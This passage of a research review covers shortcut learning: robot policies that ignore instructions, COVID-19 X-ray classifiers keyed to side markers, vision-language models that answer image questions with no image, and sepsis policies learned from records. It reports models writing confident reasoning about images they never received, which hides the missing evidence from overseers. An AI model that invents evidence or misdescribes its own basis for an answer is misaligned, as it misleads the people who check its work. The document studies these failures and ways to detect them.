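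*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to an imbalance in the training data. Each demonstration contains many camera frames, each with its own movement, but only one instruction. The part of the model that produces movements usually starts from random settings, and it can learn from such data to predict most movements from the images alone.

Earlier tests gave similar results. LIBERO-PRO, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the LIBERO tasks in two ways that Xu and colleagues also use. One swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction, and the other keeps the scene but names a different object in it. Two older models, OpenVLA and π0, succeeded in 0% of trials under both changes. They failed even with the familiar instruction, so they had apparently learned where to reach more than which object to reach for. π0.5 did better when objects moved, succeeding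 in 17 to 38% of trials on three of the four task sets, but it succeeded in no more than 1% when the instruction named a different object. LIBERO-CF, a test by Fang and colleagues, also gives robots alternative instructions that they could carry out in an existing scene. Jiang and colleagues say their own results corroborate the LIBERO-CF findings and extend them to world-action models.

### What random sentences did

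If the robots ignored the instruction, replacing it with nonsense should not lower their success rate. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing either the names of objects with random nouns or the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as "Please inspect the purple umbrella carefully". They counted how often the robot still completed the original task. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the four models.

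| LIBERO task set | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98–99% | 74–99% | 37–75% |
| Object | 98–100% | 83–97% | 49–87% |
| Long | 92–99% | 82–94% | 48–80% |
| Goal | 97–98% | 49–82% | 4–12% |

The Goal tasks stand out, probably because the starting scene reveals less about the task. In the Object set, the objects on the table differ from task to task, so a policy can often infer the task from what it sees. The Goal set varies what the robot has to do, and the same starting scene fits several tasks. A policy that picked at random among the ten Goal tasks would be right about 10% of the time, close to the models' success rate with a random sentence. Random nouns lowered success less because the rest of the sentence, including the verb, still narrows the choice.

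So the models can use language when a task requires it. π0.5 succeeded in 98% of Goal tasks with the right instruction, but only 12% without it. High success on the other three sets is much weaker evidence that a model follows instructions, because the models completed many of those tasks when given irrelevant instructions.

On the Object tasks, random sentences cut the success of GR00T N1.7 from 98.5% to 52.8%, so the instruction clearly affected what the robot did. Yet in the experiment with new targets, when a sensible instruction named a different object, the robot went for the old one in 96.5% of trials. An overseer who relied on a scrambling test would see a large drop and conclude that the policy depends on its instructions. It does, in that an unfamiliar sentence disrupts it, but only a counterfactual test with a valid alternative instruction shows that it usually fails to switch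 to the object the user names.

### Encoding an instruction and using it

After fine-tuning, the further training that fits a general robot model to particular tasks, the networks still encoded the name of the requested object, such as "milk", even when the arm went for the ketchup. Jiang and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 60 combinations of scene and target, made up of ten simulated scenes with six possible targets each, and averaged the internal activity at the positions of the instruction's words. A probe trained to identify the requested object from this average was almost always right on cases held back from its training. The same was true of 36 combinations from the real robots.

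Recovering the object's name is less surprising than it may sound, because the probes read from the places where the instruction enters the network. The result rules out the complete loss of the name from that part of the network, but it doesn't show that the name reaches the part that moves the arm. Jiang and colleagues state that high probe accuracy does not establish that a network uses the information. The experiment with new targets did test use, and the action mostly stayed the same.

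Jiang and colleagues then looked for the point at which the instruction loses its influence. They read out the movement that each model was preparing at successive layers, and compared it with the movement prepared under the original instruction. A new target did alter these intermediate movements, more than a random noun did and less than a random sentence. But the comparison measures only the size of the change, so an arm that wobbled on its way to the ketchup would also register one. (It also rests on a single successful run for each model.)

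They also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the movement, using the model's attention, the mechanism by which one part of a network draws on information from another. For π0.5, the instruction accounted for 26 to 28% of the measured contribution on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. Images or the robot's own position contributed more. These figures are hard to interpret because a single word can settle which object to pick up, so a quarter may be enough.

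The change inside the networks after fine-tuning is more informative. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's internal activity at the instruction's words grouped mainly by the requested object, but afterwards, in the middle layers, it grouped mainly by scene. This is consistent with a policy that has learned to infer the task from the scene. It does not prove that the regrouping causes the failure, nor do Jiang and colleagues claim that it does. A stronger test would alter the encoded object inside the network and check whether the arm's movement changes.

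### Scenes in which only the instruction settles the task

If a familiar scene reveals the task, one remedy is to build scenes that don't. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this for both training and testing. Every demonstration and every test has its own layout and set of distractor objects. Every scene also contains several object-destination combinations that the robot has seen in training, so the robot needs the instruction to know which object to put where.

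Wilcox and colleagues also record what a robot does when it fails. If $S$ is the rate at which it completes the requested task and $D$ the rate at which it completes some other feasible task in the scene, the language following rate is

$$L = \frac{S}{S+D}$$

This is the share of completed tasks that were the right ones. A robot that chose at random among four feasible tasks, and did them all equally well, would get 25%. If we apply the formula to Jiang and colleagues' simulated experiment and count the old target as the only wrong task, π0.5 gets about 14% and GR00T N1.7 gets less than 1%.

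After training on MESA's demonstrations, π0.5 had a language following rate of 87.6% on familiar kinds of task with one arm. Its success rate was 62.8%, which implies that it completed a wrong task in roughly 9% of trials and no task in most of the rest. The two experiments differ too much to compare their rates directly. Still, the same model followed instructions most of the time after training in which the scene alone no longer revealed the task, so its design does not seem to prevent it from following them. However, the language following rate leaves out every trial in which the robot completes nothing, and in some of those trials it may have been heading for the wrong object.

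Training in ambiguous scenes also doesn't teach a robot the names of things it has never handled. On two-armed tasks with new categories of object, π0.5's language following rate fell from 92.9% to 28.7%, so it completed wrong tasks more than twice as often as right ones. The rate was 55.6% for GR00T N1.6, which keeps its pretrained vision and language network frozen during robot training. It was 79.5% for GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model that moved the arms by issuing commands and had no training on these tasks. GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded less often than π0.5 on the familiar two-armed tasks (41.2% against 68.7%) but more often on those with unfamiliar objects (52.4% against 18.6%).

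## Medical image models that score well without the disease or without the image

A researcher who suspects that a Pong agent ignores the ball can freeze the opponent's paddle and see whether the agent still plays. Medical image models are harder to test because nobody can X-ray the same patient at the same moment with and without a disease. Researchers instead alter existing images, or remove them and see whether the model's answers get worse.

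### Classifiers that recognised where an X-ray came from

In 2020, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Radiologists look for the disease in the lungs, where it can appear as cloudy patches. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from such signs.

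COVID-19 was new, so developers gathered positive X-rays from an online repository of images from scientific papers and websites, and took negative X-rays from a much larger collection from a single American hospital. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt this mixture with 408 images from the repository, about three quarters positive, and 112,120 from the hospital, all negative. A network could therefore do well by identifying which collection an image came from. For example, the letters marking the patient's left or right side differed in style, and the shoulders tended to appear higher in the positive images. Some images from papers also had arrows on them. In a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek called this "worst-case confounding", which lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

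The team then tested the networks on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, and repeated the experiment with the training and test sets swapped. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a dissertation that includes the audit, gives the results.

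| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same sources | AUC on X-rays from the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Online repository and American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half its advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs showed a similar drop, including COVID-Net, a design built for this task. The result in the second row surprised the team, because they had expected X-rays from one region to offer fewer shortcuts. But the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

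The gap might instead have arisen because the first network learned real signs of disease that were too faint in many of the Spanish X-rays, since images in scientific papers probably show clearer signs than ordinary ones. To test this, the team relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the gap remained.

Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the side markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Because such maps are weak evidence, the team checked them by editing the X-rays. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about one in two. For the positive patient, the estimated odds fell from about 22,000:1 to about 80:1, so the network still classified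 the image as positive and must have been using other cues too. The team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image, and at most four had as large an effect. Similar swaps in a sample of 20 images confirmed that the markers mattered across the dataset.

### What the generated X-rays added

Editing by hand tests only the cues that someone already suspects. To look for others, DeGrave and colleagues used a method called CycleGAN to generate counterfactual images, which are X-rays altered to look as if they had the opposite label. One network, $G$, turns negative X-rays into ones that look positive, and another, $F$, does the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish real images from generated ones, and $G$ and $F$ learn to produce images that those two networks misclassify as real.

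With only that aim, $G$ could produce a convincing X-ray of a completely different patient. The training therefore also penalises any difference that remains after an image has gone through both networks and back to its original label:

$$L_{\mathrm{cyc}} = E\big[\lVert F(G(X)) - X \rVert_1\big] + E\big[\lVert G(F(Y)) - Y \rVert_1\big]$$

Here $X$ is a negative image, $Y$ is a positive one, and the double bars denote the sum of the differences between pixels. The penalty encourages the networks to keep the patient recognisable and change mainly the features that distinguish the two labels.

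The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, so the data did contain real signs of disease. But $G$ and $F$ also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders. $G$ and $F$ did not use the COVID-19 classifiers, so these changes show only what a network could learn from the data. The team therefore ran the classifiers on the generated images. The classifiers reliably gave the opposite diagnosis, which suggests that the alterations included most of what they relied on. The hand-made swaps are better evidence of how much was due to the lungs and how much to the markers, because the generated images changed both at once.

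The team cropped each X-ray to its central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the networks, but this did not improve the networks' performance on images from the other sources. The team thinks the networks switched to other cues, such as the position of the shoulder blades or the size of the heart's shadow. An ablation test that removes only one of these cues could therefore make it look unimportant.

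### Shortcuts that still work at a new hospital

The AUC of 0.76 probably also overstates how well the first network recognised disease. In both datasets, men were more likely than women to be positive. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained the same kind of network to identify a patient's sex, it reached an AUC of about 0.95 or better even on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore raise its score by guessing the patient's sex, even on the external test. That guess would be of little use to a doctor, who already knows the patient's sex.

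This experiment shows that the information is available, but not that the classifiers used it. Its availability still means that a good result at a new hospital does not rule out a shortcut.

Better data helped more than cropping. The team built another training set in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Although this set was about one twentieth the size of the earlier Spanish one, networks trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the American and online images, up from 0.70. They also scored about as well on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, but the saliency maps still highlighted some areas outside the lungs. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, checked whole datasets with networks that detect particular cues. It found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx,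 an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

The faulty classifiers probably did little direct harm. Imaging Technology News reported that several hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, possibly only for research. It quoted DeGrave as saying that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent" because doctors relied on laboratory tests.

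### Questions about images that nobody supplied

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can often answer without an image, whereas the COVID-19 classifiers needed an X-ray. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which their makers have since replaced. On average, each model described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

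Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. In medicine, mirages were biased towards disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of image, 200 times each, without supplying any images, and its answers often included heart attacks and melanomas. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, such a model may diagnose cancer instead of asking for the photograph.

The team then took six established benchmarks, three medical and three general, and ran four models on them with and without the images or video frames. They defined the mirage score as

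$$\text{Mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

The mirage score doesn't account for lucky guesses, which matter with multiple-choice questions. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and 43.8% without them, so its mirage score is 71%. But random guessing among five options would get 20% right, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the score to 57%.

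The results are also slightly inconsistent. Asadi and colleagues state that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them, which would put every mirage score above 50%. But their counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, 335 right answers without images and 68.8% accuracy with them, imply a score of 47%. Perhaps the figures come from different runs. Either way, models could answer a large share of these questions without the images.

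### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

If the text of a benchmark gives away the answers, a text-only model should be able to learn them. Asadi and colleagues tested this on *ReXVQA* (2025), a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 100,000 of the questions and answers with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the frontier models, some of them probably more than a hundred times its size, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

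The model outscored radiologists, but the comparison favored it. The reader study in *ReXVQA* used 200 cases and three residents, who are doctors still training as radiologists, and the best of them got 77.27% right. If Asadi and colleagues used these readers for their comparison, as seems likely, the model did not beat experienced specialists. It also had 100,000 practice questions in the benchmark's style. But these advantages make the result more damaging to the benchmark, because no amount of practice with the questions should let anyone report what is on an X-ray they haven't seen.

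### Why the models did worse when told to guess

Benchmark designers already knew that some questions can be answered without the image. To find them, they commonly tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. When told to guess, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored lower in 23, higher in five and the same in two.

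The team suggests that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question states, but when it assumes an image is there, it also draws on patterns absorbed from similar questions. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which fits this explanation. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the instruction to guess makes the prompt less like the training questions. The team did not examine the models' internals and calls its explanation inferential.

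Whichever explanation is right, removing only the questions that a model can guess will leave in others that it can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of its 1,730 questions correctly with no images.

### Written reasoning about evidence the model never had

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning usually didn't show an overseer that the image was missing. The models seldom mentioned the statistical clues they must have relied on, and instead described an image that would justify their answer. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones that models wrote with the image present.

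The text-only model could not take in images, yet it also wrote explanations that referred to features of the X-ray, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations. It had learned from examples what such explanations usually contain. A model's description of a shadow on the left lung is therefore no evidence that it examined the left lung. Even a correct description may be an educated guess, because the text that suggests the diagnosis also suggests what the X-ray would show.

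### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a repair called B-Clean. Each model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images. The tester then discards every question that any model got right and runs all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions to discard.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after |
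|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 81.0%, 72.8% | 68.0%, 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% | 65.9%, 39.1% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 68.8%, 23.2% | 63.5%, 22.1% |

The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, so at least some of the original rankings reflected skill with text.

The lower figures don't measure the models' true visual ability, because B-Clean also discards questions that a model got right by luck. If three models chose at random and independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would discard all of those, even if they could be answered only from the image. On the remaining questions, every model chose a wrong answer from the text alone. A model that still gives some weight to the text when it has the image can therefore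 score below chance, which may be why GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% on MicroVQA.

Asadi and colleagues treat the results as relative. The cleaned benchmark supports comparison only among the models used to clean it, because a new model may be able to answer some of the remaining questions from text alone. Cleaning also does not stop developers from training later models, perhaps unintentionally, on public questions and answers.

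### Whether a model uses an image when it has one

A high score without images shows that the benchmark is a poor test of vision, but not that the model ignores images when it gets them. A doctor who can often guess a diagnosis from the patient's history may still examine the scan. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images, and their figures suggest that GPT-5.1 does use them. It answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without, so unless luck differed greatly between the runs, the images changed its answer on at least 185 questions.

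Replacing the image is a more direct test than removing it. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, took 40 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that models rely on brittle associations between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. The result also shows that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have kept its old answers. Since 83.3% of those were now wrong, it could have scored no more than 16.7%.

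In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the response without it was that the model could not answer. They also reworded each question four times to find pairs with the same image and nearly the same wording but opposite labels, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the topic.

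Linear probes trained on these pairs predicted the label from the models' main stream of internal activity with 57 to 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier using only the words of the responses got 45 to 67%. The activity therefore seems to carry some information about the label beyond the wording, but not enough for an overseer to determine whether a particular diagnosis came from the scan. Probes that compared the activity with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one case, which is less surprising because the label itself came from comparing the two runs.

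Ben-Levi and colleagues think that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. To estimate how much the text helps, they compare the probability that a model gives the correct answer $a^*$ after reading the question $Q$ with the probability it gives after an empty prompt, $Q_\emptyset$, such as "What is the answer?":

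$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so reading the question roughly tripled the probability of the right answer. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the average was −0.41, so reading the question made the right answer less likely, yet mirage-like responses were common there too. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model was imagining an image, and that cleaning up a benchmark's text would not stop it. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed.

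The labels are also open to doubt. Hao and Floresca (2026) argue in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* that a model's answers with and without the image may match because its guess from the text happened to be right. If the scan shows a fracture and the question hints at one, a model that reads the scan and a model that ignores it will both answer yes. Hao and Floresca instead start with questions that a model answers correctly and confidently, then gradually blur the image or add noise until nothing of it is left.

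Only one of Hao and Floresca's three models, MedGemma, had enough such answers to study. They found the point at which its share of confident, correct answers had fallen to the score it would have got by always giving the most common answer. At that point, MedGemma still committed to an answer in 16 to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage, although it could decline. Hao and Floresca caution that some of these answers may have used what remained of the image.

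### Why ordinary training leaves the question open

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training does so little to discourage mirages. Let $\theta^*$ be the best possible model and $\theta_{\text{text}}$ the best model that ignores the image. Under the standard training loss, the gap between them is

$$L(\theta_{\text{text}}) - L(\theta^*) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

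The right-hand side is the information that the image $V$ provides about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If the question nearly settles the answer, the gap is close to zero, and more data of the same kind will not widen it. Training also rarely includes missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to one. Benchmarks can even penalise a model for correctly refusing to answer when the image is missing. On 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image, Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mostly refused and scored 3.4%, while GPT-5 scored 37.7%.

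Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B black images, wrong images of the same kind and wrong images of another kind, and counted how often it answered as if the image supported the question. It did so 44.7% of the time at first, and 96.4% of the time after further training on questions with their correct images. When the training also included all three kinds of bad image, with a refusal as the correct response, the rate fell to 6.1%. However, the model then failed to answer 22.2% of questions that had good images, up from 1.6%.

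Training with only some kinds of bad images was much less effective. After training on correct and black images, the model never answered a question paired with a black image, but it still answered 91.6% of the questions paired with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. An overseer who tested that model only by blanking out the image would have concluded that it checks its evidence.

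## Pneumonia and sepsis policies learned from past treatment

The COVID-19 classifiers relied partly on marks unrelated to disease. A policy can also go wrong by learning something true about patients. Hospital records show how patients fared under the treatment their doctors chose, so a pattern in them may hold only while doctors keep choosing that treatment. A policy that changes the treatment can therefore invalidate the pattern it learned.

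### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the 1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports on eight models trained on the records of 9,847 patients from 78 hospitals and tested on 4,352 others. The models used up to 46 findings, such as age, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma, to predict whether a patient would die.

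*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that produced rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the records because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death below that of the others. Caruana's lecture slides, *Transparent ML* (2017), add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A policy that sent these patients home because of their low recorded risk would have taken away the care that made the risk low.

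The models had information about asthma but not about the treatment that followed. Cooper and colleagues had data only on hospital patients, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that fails for patients with asthma.

To illustrate the reversal with invented numbers, suppose asthma doubles the risk of death with or without intensive care, and doctors send 90% of patients with asthma to intensive care but only 10% of the others.

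| | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths in ordinary care | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with asthma | 54 of 900 (6%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 74 (7.4%) |
| 1,000 patients without asthma | 3 of 100 (3%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 93 (9.3%) |

A model trained only on asthma and death will correctly predict that patients with asthma die less often. If a hospital therefore gave them all ordinary care, 200 would die instead of 74. Retraining the model without asthma as an input would not help much, since it would then predict a risk of about 8% for everyone, even though patients with asthma have a 20% risk in ordinary care. Testing the model at another hospital wouldn't expose the problem either if doctors there also rushed these patients to intensive care.

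In this example, comparing patients who had the same treatment reveals the danger only because asthma is the only thing that affects who gets intensive care. Real doctors also respond to things the records may omit, such as how ill a patient looks.

### Why the project rejected its most accurate network

Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network was the most accurate model, but that the project chose logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each finding. The table gives each model's AUC on two sets of patients. The figures in the first column come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which counted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as deaths.

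| Model | Death or severe complications (2,287 patients) | Death (14,199 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.863 | about 0.86 |
| Readable rules | 0.851 | not given |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Readable additive model from 2015 | not given | 0.858 |

The gap of 0.09 in the first column probably overstates how much predictive performance the project gave up. Logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that its input selection method caused the lower score with 1,601. The readable rules were not significantly worse than the network. In the 1997 study, among the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival under each model, death rates differed by less than one percentage point between models.

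The team could have repaired the asthma problem in the network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. But they worried that the network had probably learned similar patterns that nobody could see. If doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, the network might have learned to send them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

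Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that was about as accurate as the network but still readable:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, and each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one finding raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers a few pairs of findings, which people can view as heat maps. The model had again learned the asthma pattern, which was visible as a graph. A doctor can set that graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model.

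The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains this too. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the team believes the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which nobody noticed because the rule-based method had not found them. If so, the team was right to worry, and fixing the asthma pattern alone would have left the network unsafe.

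Editing still requires knowledge from outside the records. Setting the asthma graph to zero gives patients with asthma the same risk as similar patients without it, which is too low if they stay at home. Redrawing the graph requires choosing a number that cannot be estimated from the records. The edited model will also probably score slightly worse on the old records, because patients with asthma did survive more often in them, so an overseer who judged the edit by accuracy alone would reverse it.

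### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment, whereas the pneumonia models predicted an outcome and left treatment to doctors. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they vary widely in how much of each they give and when.

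The team took records of 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and split as much as 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. They sorted patients' conditions, described by 48 variables, into 750 states, and treatments into 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. They used most of the records to estimate how likely a patient in each state was to move to each other state after each treatment. Survival scored 100 points and death scored minus 100. An algorithm then found the treatment with the highest expected score in each state, choosing only among treatments that doctors had used fairly often.

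The resulting policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had. The team tested it on records from 128 other intensive care units. Doctors there had given vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. The policy's estimated value was 84.5 points, against 56.9 for the doctors. A value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% died in hospital. Roughly halving deaths by changing two kinds of dose would be an extraordinary improvement, so it matters how the team made the estimate.

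### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

No doctor in the records was following the AI Clinician, but some happened to give the treatment it would have recommended. Importance weighting uses the patients who received that treatment to estimate how all patients would have fared under the AI Clinician's recommendations.

Let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the share of patients in state $s$ to whom doctors gave treatment $a$, and $\pi_1(a \mid s)$ the probability that the new policy would give it. If doctors gave the recommended treatment to one patient in four, each of those patients has to stand in for four, so the calculation divides $\pi_1$ by $\pi_0$. It multiplies these ratios over all the steps of patient $i$'s stay to get a weight $w_i$, then takes the weighted average of the patients' scores $R_i$:

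$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The AI Clinician recommends a single treatment in each state, so one departure by a doctor would reduce a patient's weight to zero. To avoid this, Komorowski and colleagues treated the policy as if it followed its recommendation 99% of the time and chose something else 1% of the time. A departure still reduces the weight to almost nothing. If doctors in some state choose equally often between the recommended treatment and one other, a match roughly doubles the patient's weight, while a mismatch cuts it to less than a thousandth of its previous value, assuming the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments.

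The stays averaged about 14 steps. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of matching the policy at each step, their treatment would match it throughout a 14-step stay for only one patient in 16,384. The team chose its policy using data from 3,417 patients.

The estimate can therefore depend on very few people. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

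The effective sample size is 1,000 if 1,000 patients have equal weights, but about four if one patient has a weight of 1,000 and the other 999 have a weight of 1. That one patient accounts for half the estimate, so if everyone else survives, that patient's death lowers the policy's estimated value from 100 to about zero. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* explains that dividing by the total weight, as in the formula for $\hat V$, makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

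The problem persists in much larger datasets. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke. In one analysis of 44,894 patients, the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, while the common rule of thumb is at least 10%.

More records would reduce this instability but not confounding by treatment. The weights correct only for differences that the 750 states capture. If doctors gave more fluid to patients who looked worse in some unrecorded way, those patients' deaths would make the fluid look harmful, however many patients the estimate included.

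### What the critics said and how the team replied

Before the AI Clinician appeared, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), by Gottesman and colleagues, tested four modern forms of importance weighting on sepsis records and judged such methods unreliable for the problem. The two groups also worked together. Three of the AI Clinician's authors joined Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues in writing *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019).

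Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, were much harsher. They pointed to the original paper's finding that, in most of its 500 models, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the weighting favoured healthy patients who needed little treatment. The weighting also largely ignored patients who died after their doctors departed from the policy, while the doctors' score included those deaths.

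In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy used only the healthiest patients, but said that the AI Clinician could not have the same bias because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This rules out an estimate based only on the healthiest patients, but the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's policy could still have been somewhat healthier than the rest. The no-drug result shows that the method can produce a misleading ranking when that happens.

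The critics also said the policy neglected blood pressure, which experts consider essential when giving vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues built their own version and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for many hours while the policy recommended no treatment. They blamed the scoring, which rewarded only survival, and the four-hour time steps. If a patient's pressure collapses and a doctor restores it with vasopressors within four hours, the average for that period may look normal, and a policy could learn to give the drug to people with normal pressure.

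Komorowski and colleagues replied that one patient's case proves little, especially since the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They conceded that four-hour intervals were coarse but defended scoring by survival. Trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and some treatments that improved short-term measurements had made long-term survival worse. So the policy could still be right despite its unusual response to blood pressure, though the reply did not show that it was.

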